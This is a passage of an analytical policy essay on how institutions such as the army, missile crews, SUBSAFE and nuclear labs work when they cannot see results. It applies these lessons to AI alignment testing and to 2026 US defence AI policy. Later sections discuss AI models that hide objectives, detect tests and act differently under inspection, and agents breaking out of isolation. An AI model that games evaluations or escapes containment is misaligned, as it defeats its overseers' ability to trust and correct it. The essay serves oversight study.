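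The wartime examples also fit Wilson's theory poorly, because he expected results to become easier to see once fighting started. Officers in Iraq who had to inspect 150 polling sites filled in the spreadsheet although, in one colonel's view, nobody could have visited them all. By the same officers' account, American units' ratings of the readiness of their local partner forces fell when a new American unit arrived and rose when it was about to leave, which made each unit look successful. Wilson's theory can partly explain this, since nobody would know how well a local force could fight alone until the Americans had gone. It explains less well a case in which soldiers did not report real contact with the enemy because the required PowerPoint "storyboard" took too long to prepare.

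Wong and Gerras recommended that the army admit the problem, restrain its habit of adding requirements, and accept honest reports of incomplete work. They suggested that leaders might aim for 100% but be satisfied with a report of 85% in some areas, almost exactly the share of required training that the 2002 calendar had room for. In 2018 the army's civilian head, Mark Esper, dropped some mandatory training. In the closing part of the study, republished as *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, Wong and Gerras concede that such lies may always have existed in large bureaucracies. If so, cutting required training to 256 days would reduce the lies but not end them.

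### Perfect scores in the missile force

Officers responsible for launching America's land-based nuclear missiles took a written proficiency test every month. Nobody could observe their real task, which was to carry out a launch order correctly in a nuclear war. Commanders could see the test scores, and came to treat them as a measure of readiness.

The test scores also affected careers. Officers needed 90% to pass, but Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, said they had cheated because they felt they had to score 100%. The Air Force's investigators found that leaders had pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that helped weaker colleagues. According to the Observer-Reporter, the investigators thought this had blurred the line between acceptable help and cheating.

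At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers led by a ring of four shared answers to monthly tests by mobile phone. PBS reports that the cheating began as early as November 2011 and continued until November 2013. According to Breaking Defense's *UPDATED*, the investigation found the behaviour of 79 officers unacceptable. Of these, 67 had received answers or other information about the test, and five had known about the cheating without reporting it.

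Other counts are higher. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 100 officers came under suspicion and that investigators couldn't substantiate nine of the allegations, leaving 91. Its *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) gives a total of roughly 190 launch officers at the base, so nearly half were implicated.

The investigators concluded that none of the commanders knew about the specific forms of cheating, and high scores gave them no reason to look. Air Force agents discovered the cheating by accident. Harper (2014) reports in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* that they were investigating several officers for suspected drug activity when they found test material on launch officers' phones. According to Newstalk KGVO, the Air Force admitted in its report that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden.

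The officers who cheated weren't necessarily incompetent. Someone who could have scored 95% honestly may have used the shared answers to get the last five points. But once half the officers might have had the answers, a commander who promoted those with perfect scores could easily have passed over an honest officer with 96%. The scores no longer measured what the crews knew, and that knowledge was itself only a partial guide to how they would behave in a war.

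The Air Force removed nine commanders and let the wing commander resign, but punished nobody above the wing. It also retested the whole missile force. Lyle describes a wider improvement programme in *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*. A separate team studied morale, and one of its members, Lowther (2015), looks back on the response in *A year later*.

One of the changes was to grade the monthly tests as pass or fail. An officer who can already pass then has no reason to cheat for a higher score, though one who expects to fail still does. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies a similar policy.

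### Authorising government computers

A spy can copy files from a government network and leave every original in place, so the network's owners may believe it is secure for months after the break-in. American agencies still have to decide whether to trust their systems. Before a system goes into use, a senior official reviews the evidence that it has the required protections, such as access controls and backups, and signs an "authority to operate".

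Critics have long complained that the authorisation process became a paper exercise. Staff spent months writing documents that described a system as it stood on one day. The resulting authorisation typically lasted up to three years, even if a new flaw appeared the following week.

Auditors have often found that the paperwork itself was deficient. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid one. By then intruders had copied files from background checks for security clearances. The office discovered the theft, which affected 21.5 million people, in 2015.

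The missing authorisations were a sign of real weakness, so this office's paperwork was somewhat informative. But auditors could count them months before anyone noticed that data was missing. Completing the 11 files wouldn't have removed the intruders unless somebody had found them in the process. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has listed federal information security as a high-risk area since 1997. This is weak evidence against authorisation, because attackers also improved over that time.

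The Pentagon adopted the Risk Management Framework for these decisions in 2014. The government's standards institute had published the framework in 2010, partly to move agencies from occasional certification to continuous monitoring. By 2025 Pentagon officials were calling the framework itself the problem, and MeriTalk reports that they had vowed for months to "blow up" the system. The Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense, announced a replacement on 24 September. In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), it called the old framework "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and promised to end "snapshot in time" assessments.

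The replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Its ten principles include automation and continuous monitoring. *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (Sivesind, 2025) describes it as a major change from periodic checkpoints. Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) points out that the construct doesn't replace the separate certification scheme for defence contractors, although contractors may have to supply live monitoring data in future.

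The construct's novelty is debatable. Price (2025) argues in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* that the key to making it work was already in the standards institute's original guidance, which linked the risks to a single system with those to a mission and to the whole organisation. On that view, officials turned a risk management framework into a checklist and could do the same to its successor.

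By late 2026, most public information about the replacement still concerned its design and aims. The department had not published figures showing that intruders succeed less often against systems under the new construct. Automated monitoring should reveal some faults much sooner, such as a missing security update. It is less likely to reveal a spy who uses a stolen password to read what the password's owner is allowed to read. If managers start judging staff by how much of the monitoring screen is green, staff will have a reason to prioritize whatever turns it green.

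Computer security has one large advantage over alignment here, because an agency can run a seeded-fault test by hiring friendly hackers to break into its systems and seeing whether anyone notices. The Pentagon could run such attacks on systems under the old and new schemes and compare how many succeed. Without such a comparison, the case against the old framework depends heavily on complaints from people who worked with it and from the department that wanted to replace it.

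### Hidden results and other causes

| Case | Hidden result | Visible substitute | How people found the gap | Other important causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Whether a rare fire would occur | A signed safety case | An inquiry after 14 deaths | Savings targets, reorganisation, a contractor that concealed unfinished work |
| Army training | Whether units would do well in a war | Certificates and reports near 100% | Researchers asked officers | 297 days of requirements for 256 days |
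| Missile crews | Whether crews would perform in a nuclear war | Monthly test scores | A drug investigation | Misplaced loyalty among colleagues, weak leadership |
| Government computers | Whether intruders could get in, or already had | An authority to operate | Audits, breaches and users' complaints | Slow manual work, better attackers |

The missile crews fit the theory best. Their commanders couldn't see how a crew would perform in a real war, but they could see its written test scores, and they based career decisions on those scores. If they could have watched each crew in one, they would have had little use for the test.

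Seeing the outcome would have helped the army less, because its officers had too little time regardless of how the training turned out. The Nimrod case falls in between. Nobody could observe a fire that hadn't happened yet, but engineers could study the pipe and the fuel couplings beside it. BAE Systems also had a commercial reason to present the job as finished, and the project team was too busy or too complacent to check. A contractor can hand over unfinished work even to an agency whose results everyone can see, although somebody would probably find out sooner.

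The cases also differ in whether the documents were false. Army officers and missile crews produced false records, which a determined auditor could have exposed by watching a training session or supervising a test. For the Nimrod, much of the bad news was in reports that the responsible people didn't read.

An authority to operate can be entirely accurate and still give little information about whether an intruder will get in. Bromley and Powell described this gap between means and ends, and this case most resembles the danger for AI testing. It is also the case with the least evidence about how much of the paperwork was useless.

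None of this shows how often procedure fails. All four cases became well known because something went wrong, and safety cases that work don't lead to public inquiries. Haddon-Cave looked beyond the Nimrod and found the same defects in what he called a significant proportion of military safety cases, but he was not giving a count. The safety researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note more generally that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost.

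Studying only aircraft that crashed can make worthless safety cases look much more common than they are. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 aircraft have worthless safety cases and 10% of them crash, while only 2% of the 700 with sound safety cases do. The first group would have 30 crashes and the second 14. An investigator who read only the files of those 44 aircraft would find worthless safety cases in 68% of them, more than twice the true share of 30%.

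## Procedures and judgement that worked without visible results

The US Navy has required a thick file of safety records for its submarines since 1963, and no submarine certified under those rules has sunk. The Nimrod that crashed also had a thick safety file, so the amount of paperwork can't explain the Navy's record. Nuclear weapons laboratories, aid agencies and intelligence forecasters have also found ways to work towards results that they see late, rarely or not at all. Some of these cases are much better evidence than others, and an agency responsible for alignment could copy only parts of them.

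### Submarines and the loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive off the American coast, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave a congressional committee the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by forcing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

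The Navy let Thresher sail even though ultrasound tests had found substandard pipe joints. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During her last shipyard visit, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the checks didn't delay the ship. About 20 joints, or 14%, were substandard. If the 145 were typical, more than 400 of the 3,000 were substandard, and allowing for sampling error the number was probably between 250 and 580.

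Fifty-four days after the sinking, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme. It covers only keeping water out of the hull and being able to recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. In a chapter on SUBSAFE in *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this narrow scope made the extra work acceptable, because the strictest rules apply only to parts related to flooding.

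For those parts, the Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning a statement of fact based on an observation, measurement or test that somebody else can verify. A welder must qualify in the particular procedure, the shipyard must calibrate its gauges, and whoever does the work must sign for it. The Navy won't certify a weld if its record is missing, however good the welder was. It also doesn't accept estimates of how likely an accident is, because usually nobody can verify them.

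Three separate groups share the authority. Programme managers answer for cost and schedule, but they can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A third office runs SUBSAFE and checks whether the other two comply. According to Sullivan, any of them can stop a certification until they have resolved the problem. Audit teams have 20 to 30 members, about 80% of whom come from other places that do SUBSAFE work. They inspect a sample of the installed equipment as well as the records.

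#### Why the paperwork stayed tied to safety

Engineers know how each of these checks helps prevent flooding. Water pressure rises with depth and can burst a weak pipe joint, letting in the sea. A shipyard can examine the joint with ultrasound, test the pipe with pressurized water, and then take the submarine on sea trials, often with some of its designers and senior managers on board. If someone proposed dropping one of the checks, an engineer could say which possible cause of flooding would go unchecked.

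SUBSAFE is therefore only a partial exception to Wilson's theory. The disaster is hidden until it happens, but the Navy has broken it down into smaller results that people can observe, such as whether a joint leaks. Wilson would recognise much of this as production work. The Navy can break the disaster down this way because engineers have a theory of flooding that they have tested many times.

Even when engineers have such a theory, paper checks can fail if nobody applies them to the real object. Leveson also describes the loss of an $800 million American military satellite in 1999. An engineer preparing the rocket's flight software typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The contractor's quality assurance staff checked only that the report containing the number had the proper signatures. Independent testers used values other than the ones that would fly. Engineers at the launch site noticed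 odd readings a week before launch, but colleagues explained them away.

#### The record since 1963

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat by Sullivan's count, or 15 by Leveson's, about one every three years. It has since lost USS Scorpion, in 1968, with 99 men on board. The Navy had postponed Scorpion's SUBSAFE inspections to get her back to sea sooner, so she had no certificate. But the most likely cause of her loss was an explosion of one of her own torpedoes, which SUBSAFE doesn't cover, so she is weak evidence for or against the programme.

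The years from 1946 to 1963 are a fairer baseline than the whole period, because the earlier boats were much more primitive. Leveson lists three losses in those 18 years. At the same rate, the Navy would have lost about eight submarines between 1963 and 2010, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 300, so luck is a poor explanation. Better steel, better navigation and changes in the size of the fleet are harder to rule out, because the Navy had no comparison fleet without SUBSAFE.

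A 2005 collision provided more direct evidence. USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on, and one sailor died. The bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency surfacing system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

The programme has also come close to the failure that Wilson's theory predicts. In 1985 the Navy set up a more independent safety office, whose audits found discrepancies in SUBSAFE work. Those audits and several incidents with SUBSAFE components led to a senior review, which the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made more urgent. The reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had caught the decline before losing a submarine to it. Until then it had audited only ships, but afterwards it also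 audited whole organisations, including its own headquarters, every two years. Every year staff watch a film about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The strongest evidence against the programme's paperwork comes from a foundry in Tacoma, the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes how the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness tests for more than 240 batches of steel over 32 years. These were about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy, and the false results affected 30 submarines. No audit caught her before a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards in 2017, and the company told the Navy. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc.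 pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company then misled the Navy by suggesting that the discrepancies weren't fraud.

None of the 30 submarines sank, which suggests that the Navy's steel standards include a generous margin. It also means that a record without losses can't show that all the certificates were true. But retesting the steel easily detects this kind of fraud. If half the batches were bad and the Navy had sent ten at random to another laboratory, the chance of finding nothing wrong would have been about 1 in 1,000. Retesting doesn't give the same protection when an AI model recognises tests.

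### Nuclear warheads without explosions

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, after more than a thousand, but kept its warheads. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Security Laboratories' Annual Reporting of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Assessment* (2004) recounts that in 1995 the president ordered a yearly assessment of whether the warheads remained safe and reliable, and that Congress later wrote it into law. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the assessors must also say whether settling any question about a warhead requires an underground explosion. They therefore have an official way to report that their other evidence is insufficient, which few agencies with hidden results have.

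The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of the forces that would use the weapons to each assess the weapon types they are responsible for. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its share takes more than 1,000 people nearly 14 months and ends in a classified document of about 100 pages. Mason (2021) explains in *The state of the nuclear stockpile* that each September the laboratory's director sends the secretaries of energy and defence a letter based on this document, which is used to inform the president.

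The scientists first check whether their computer models can reproduce measurements from the old explosions. Technicians take apart a sample of stored weapons to look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age. Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion show how the materials behave under extreme pressure.

The laboratories then compare margins with uncertainties. The margin, M, is the gap between a part's expected performance and the minimum required. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the estimates could be. Suppose, in invented units, that the first stage of a warhead should release 10 units of energy and the second stage needs at least 7 to ignite, so the margin is 3. If the uncertainty is 1.5, M/U is 2, and the scientists can be fairly confident. If ageing lowers the expected energy to 9 and raises the uncertainty to 2.5, M/U falls to 0.8, and they can no longer rule out failure.

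Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore check each other's assessments. They have competed to design warheads since the 1950s, so each employs people with the knowledge and motivation to find the other's mistakes. The law also provides for teams that validate the assessments and a "red team" that challenges them.

Critics mostly doubt the uncertainty figure in the ratio of margin to uncertainty. A ratio of 2 isn't very reassuring if nobody has properly measured the uncertainty. A 2009 National Research Council review called the method valuable, but it also reported that a senior manager at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most non-nuclear parts, admitted that his colleagues' quantification of uncertainty was still a goal rather than a reality. The review also found little coordination between the laboratories in choosing which parts to analyse.

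Models that fit the explosions of the 1970s may also be less reliable for parts that have since aged or been replaced, and most of the designers who watched a real test have retired. The laboratories are also assessing weapons they designed themselves. However, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) judged that the technical means of maintaining the warheads without explosions had turned out better than its 2002 predecessor expected.

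The warheads are weaker evidence against Wilson's pessimism than the submarines. Submarines are tested every time they dive, and the USS San Francisco survived hitting an undersea mountain, but nobody has detonated one of these warheads to check the assessment letters sent to the president. If every letter had been slightly overconfident, the record would look the same. The assessment is a good example of careful reasoning from partial evidence, but its accuracy still has to be taken partly on trust.

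### Freedom for the people in the field

The Navy and the laboratories use strict procedures when they cannot see results. Another approach is to give staff more freedom to use their judgement, and two large studies suggest this can work better than close control.

Honig (2018, *When Reporting Undermines Performance*) studied more than 9,000 foreign-aid projects by nine donors, including the World Bank, in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. An aid worker may sense that a minister is about to lose his job and might want to quietly start working with the permanent officials instead. She can't prove her suspicion to headquarters, and a manager who needs numbers for a legislature may not let her act on it. Honig expected such restrictions to do the most damage in unstable countries, where plans go out of date fastest.

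To test this, he rated each donor's autonomy from 0 to 1, using surveys about its freedom from political pressure and its willingness to hand over control. He measured instability with an index of state fragility, and success with the ratings that donors or outside evaluators had given the projects, converted to a six-point scale. In simplified form, his model is:

rating = a × fragility + b × fragility × autonomy + other factors

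One more point of fragility therefore changes the predicted rating by a + b × autonomy. Honig found that a was negative and b positive, so projects did worse in more fragile countries, but less so if the donor had more autonomy. For the least autonomous donor, the predicted rating was more than half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, while the drop was much smaller for the most autonomous donors.

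The study can't show that autonomous donors did better overall. Donors may score similar projects differently, so Honig compared each donor only with itself in different countries. The study also covered only nine donors, and he treated each one's autonomy as constant over time. Donors may rate their own projects too generously, but this would distort the result only if they did so more for some kinds of project than others. Honig doesn't claim that autonomy is always better, since tight control can work well where everyone knows the right way to do the work.

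In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) used a better measure of success, independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 Nigerian government projects, and surveyed management in the 63 organisations responsible. In the working-paper version, organisations that gave officials one standard deviation more autonomy completed 18% more of their projects. Closer monitoring and stronger incentives were associated with lower completion. The International Growth Centre's *Managing bureaucracy to improve public service delivery* lists two possible reasons that the researchers examined, namely that projects are complex and involve several tasks, and that officials answer to several masters. Both would fit the economic models of Holmstrom and Milgrom and of Dixit.

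These findings are correlations, and good organisations may both finish their projects and trust their staff. The bigger problem for alignment is that most of the projects were things like roads and buildings, as Rasul and Rogger explain, and anyone can check whether a road exists. In Wilson's terms these officials did craft work, and he already recommended giving such workers freedom in the field. Aid projects are harder to judge, but somebody eventually rates them. Neither study shows what happens when staff use their judgement for years and nobody ever learns whether it was good.

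### Scoring intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts do face that problem, at least with their vaguer predictions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers discussed it in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011). An agency can judge analysts by their process, such as whether they considered other explanations and stated their assumptions, or by whether their forecasts were accurate. Analysts judged only on process may learn to produce reports that merely look rigorous. Judging only accuracy may punish a careful analyst for bad luck and lead others to hedge. Tetlock and Mellers wanted agencies to run experiments to find out which mix of the two works best.

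Analysts' accuracy can be measured if they give probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a coup an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score on a single question is weak evidence of accuracy, because an event correctly given an 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five. Luck mostly evens out over several hundred questions.

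From 2011 to 2015 the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran forecasting tournaments on this principle. Thousands of volunteers forecast elections, conflicts and economic events, and most of the outcomes were known within months. Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team. Brief training in probability and working in groups both made forecasters more accurate. The best forecasters of one year tended to stay good in the next, so some people were more skilled than others, and an agency could identify them by scoring their forecasts.

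The tournaments also let researchers directly compare holding forecasters accountable for their reasoning with holding them accountable for their accuracy. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither over ten months. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew with time. But those who answered for reasoning shared their knowledge more usefully with others. Forecasters who answered for both got some of each benefit.

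The experiment suggests that judging people by process alone is the worse option, but the better one requires questions with known answers, which an agency that can't see its results may not have. Even where answers exist, a good method may not spread. Zegart points out that analysts and their managers will adopt a better technique only if the benefits of learning it outweigh the harm to their careers, and that weak practices can survive in intelligence agencies because no competitor puts the agency out of business.

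### Four conditions, applied to alignment

The successful cases suggest four conditions that help an agency do well when it can't see its final result.

| Condition | Best example | State of alignment work | Closest part of alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tested theory linking procedure to result | Pressure, joints and flooding | Largely missing for hidden objectives | Testing whether a model can write working malware |
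| Old or partial data on outcomes | Past nuclear explosions, scored forecasts | Some, but new models date it quickly | Investigating incidents |
| Independent challenge | Rival laboratories, SUBSAFE's three authorities | Outside testers exist, with limited access and little power | Rerunning tests and reproducing faults |
| A strong professional culture | The submarine service | Young, and hard to observe from outside | Computer security, which is decades older |

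These conditions come only from cases that went well, so they have the same weakness as lessons drawn only from crashes. Agencies that failed may have met some of them too. NASA had expert engineers and a formal review before it launched Challenger in 1986. As Zegart retells it, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned the night before that cold weather might damage the rubber seals. They had observations from earlier flights, but NASA's managers were used to quantitative proof and overrode the warning. SUBSAFE reverses the burden of proof by keeping a submarine in port until there is evidence that its parts are safe.

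Challenge therefore seems to help mainly when the challenger can force a response. Honig's *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance*, a study of about 20,000 aid projects, found that policies giving the public access to donors' information were associated with better projects only if people could appeal to an independent body when a donor refused to release it.

The missing theory is the most serious gap for alignment. Engineers can explain how a bad joint sinks a submarine, but nobody can yet say which features of a model's training or internal activity reliably produce a hidden objective, or which test would always reveal one. A model may also recognise an inspection and behave differently during it, whereas seawater presses on a hull the same way whether or not an inspector is aboard. Without the theory, requiring more SUBSAFE-style evidence would produce accurate, verifiable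 records whose connection with alignment is unknown.

Old data is less useful for AI models than for warheads, whose basic design can stay the same for decades. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 between June and November 2026, and what testers learned about Fable 5 may not hold for 5.2. AI testing also has no real equivalent of the weapons laboratories' margins. A tester can report that a model misbehaved in 3% of scenarios, but she can't say how close it came to misbehaving in the others, so she can't calculate a margin (M) or its uncertainty (U).

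A government can meet the third and fourth conditions more easily. It can pay a rival team to repeat a test, give that team the power to delay approval, and recruit people who care about the work. But if these conditions hold without the first, the likely result is conscientious people carefully checking each other's use of tests that may not detect the fault. They would probably still notice sooner than a careless group that the tests had stopped working.

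Some parts of alignment work, such as testing for malware, are in a much better position. Forecasters could also be scored on questions such as whether a ministry will record a certain kind of AI incident by June, though optimists would look accurate if the ministry overlooked incidents.

The nearest equivalent of SUBSAFE would have the equally narrow purpose of keeping a model inside its boundary and ensuring that operators can shut it down and recover if it gets out. Engineers understand networks, passwords and power switches fairly well, and they can attack the boundary themselves to find weaknesses. Containing a model would still be harder than keeping water out of a submarine, as the supposedly isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face showed, because a capable model can search for weaknesses too. A certificate of this kind could be honest and useful as long as nobody presented it as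 evidence of how the model would use the access it had been given.

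## How security agencies now test and approve frontier AI

The theory predicts that a security agency responsible for alignment will fill in forms that reveal nothing, move to dangers it can measure, or avoid the job. In 2026 the Pentagon instead started removing procedures, which the theory doesn't predict. Elsewhere in the American government, officials tested models mainly for hacking ability and for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute probably did more public work on alignment itself than any other government body, but it has no power to approve a model for military use.

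### The Pentagon's January strategy

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a six-page strategy for making the American armed forces "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy committed the department to seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, and another develops AI agents to help plan campaigns and strikes. The first users of each project had six months to demonstrate it.

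Hegseth also ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" included testing and certification, data sharing, contracting, hiring and the authority to operate. He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to get the newest models to staff within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department was "blowing up" all such barriers, which it now treated as operational risks.

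The strategy mentions alignment in one sentence, where Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant models that don't do what people intend. But he didn't define the word, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about speed, so he may have meant offices that don't yet agree with one another. If he meant the models, he accepted the risk openly, which is more candid than certifying them as aligned when nobody believes it.

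The Chief Digital and AI Office has to measure how fast the projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact, and use is much easier to measure. Suppose one project leader has 50,000 users by March, while another has held a model back for two months because a tester saw something odd in its logs. The monthly report will show the 50,000 users as progress and the two months as slow deployment. If the tester was right and the delay prevented an accident, the report won't show that. The department is therefore using adoption as its measurable substitute for safety, rather than some other danger.

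Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. If each trial takes an hour, five copies of a model running around the clock can finish 3,000 trials in 25 days, and people could read the transcripts in 250 hours at five minutes each. That would reveal most faults that occur once in a few hundred uses. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes roughly three million trials, and reading those transcripts would take 250,000 hours, or a month's work for about 1,500 full-time reviewers. The main effect of the 30-day rule is therefore to leave too little time to search for rare faults, and for hidden objectives, where nobody knows in advance which tests to run.

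Hegseth still wanted models tested for "model objectivity", meaning truthful answers without ideological "tuning", and gave the same office 90 days to produce benchmarks for it. A tester can check for this by asking questions and reading the answers, but a model with a hidden objective could also answer every question truthfully.

### A missed deadline and two small test offices

The six months ended on 9 July. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, the department missed its deadline for the demonstrations and has not said where the projects stand. It may have held some demonstrations in secret. But a missed deadline doesn't look like ritual compliance, because an agency that cared only about appearances could have staged seven demonstrations fairly easily.

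The same commentary describes two offices that could test the models independently. In May 2025 Hegseth gave the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation seven days to cut its staff roughly in half. It has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to in-person work.

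With so few testers, the department relies on benchmarks that the vendors provide. In practice, much of the responsibility for alignment falls to the companies selling the models, though the Pentagon does not seem to have announced this as a policy. Leaving the work to vendors is the closest the department comes to refusing the task. War on the Rocks is arguing for more testing money, so it has a reason to emphasize the problems, but a halved staff is hard to describe favorably.

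During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude through a targeting system called Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those tests predate the campaign and measured only object recognition, so they don't establish how many of the 1,000 targets were wrong.

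Wilson would expect a war to make results easier to see, and satellites can photograph a bombed building. But if a missile hits the wrong building, the cause could be old intelligence, a hurried officer or the model. Only an investigation could establish which, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

### Mystic Depot

Two agencies asked for better tests early in 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the American spy agencies. Together they invited companies to propose an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any model, tests it and reports the results. ExecutiveGov reports that the project is called "Mystic Depot" and that proposals were due by 24 March.

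As Michael Peck reports in Military Times, the harness has to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. It also has to simulate failing networks and other operational stress, and automatically attack models with hostile prompts to see whether an enemy could hijack them. Suppliers must also provide a method for writing benchmarks. The method breaks a capability that matters for a mission into measurable tasks and defines a good score.

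In the report, a model might score 92 on convoy planning, an experienced officer 85 and a freely available model 80. A commander could use that result, and it would be better evidence than a vendor's brochure. But it would be evidence only of skill, because a model that plans carefully only when it is being scored would also get 92.

Two of the requirements come closer to alignment. The harness must let people audit AI agents safely, and the benchmarks must resist gaming. Resisting gaming may only mean that suppliers can't train their models on the answers, which is an ordinary precaution. But if it also means that models can't recognise the tests, nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. The notice shows what two agencies wanted to buy, but not whether any model has been tested with the harness.

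### Trump's two orders of June

President Trump signed two directives on AI within three days. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, deals with models that are unusually good at hacking. In it, Trump presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

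Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) works with other agencies to develop a secret benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump explicitly ruled out any licence or compulsory approval, so the government can't use this order to stop a release.

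Hacking ability is well suited to testing because the NSA can give a model a copy of a network and see whether it breaks in, and another team can repeat the attempt. The result also has some relevance to alignment, since a misaligned model is more dangerous if it can break into networks. But the test only measures what a model can do when asked. The NSA's focus on this measurable danger looks like substitution, but the president assigned the agency that focus, and foreign hackers with such models are a real threat.

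The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was ready. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the test measures or the date when companies would start. Stanciuc (2026) confirmed in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework was about hacking. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that lawmakers were attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

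Developers can't train their models to pass a secret benchmark. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the threshold were too high, a dangerous model could skip the early check.

#### The memorandum on assurance

The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers the AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves. Trump told them to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Steerability is the closest that either June directive comes to alignment.

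An agency can shape a model's behaviour without knowing how the model turned out. The memorandum defines controllability as monitoring a system's operation and outcomes and correcting it when necessary. Monitoring outcomes requires someone who can see them, and a manager can't see that an analyst's model has left out a diplomatic cable without flagging it. The definition of AI incident response has a similar gap, since it covers malfunctions, attacks and lost data but doesn't clearly cover a model that pursues the wrong goal without malfunctioning.

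Trump gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint assurance strategy and submit standard test methods. They may classify the methods and publish them only "where appropriate", so they could meet the deadline without publishing any.

Commentators disagree about the memorandum. Small Wars Journal (2026) stresses that Trump removed several layers of review that the previous administration had required before deployment. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June directives as a shift towards caution. War on the Rocks criticizes the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance, providing no money, and ordering agencies to deploy new models within a month.

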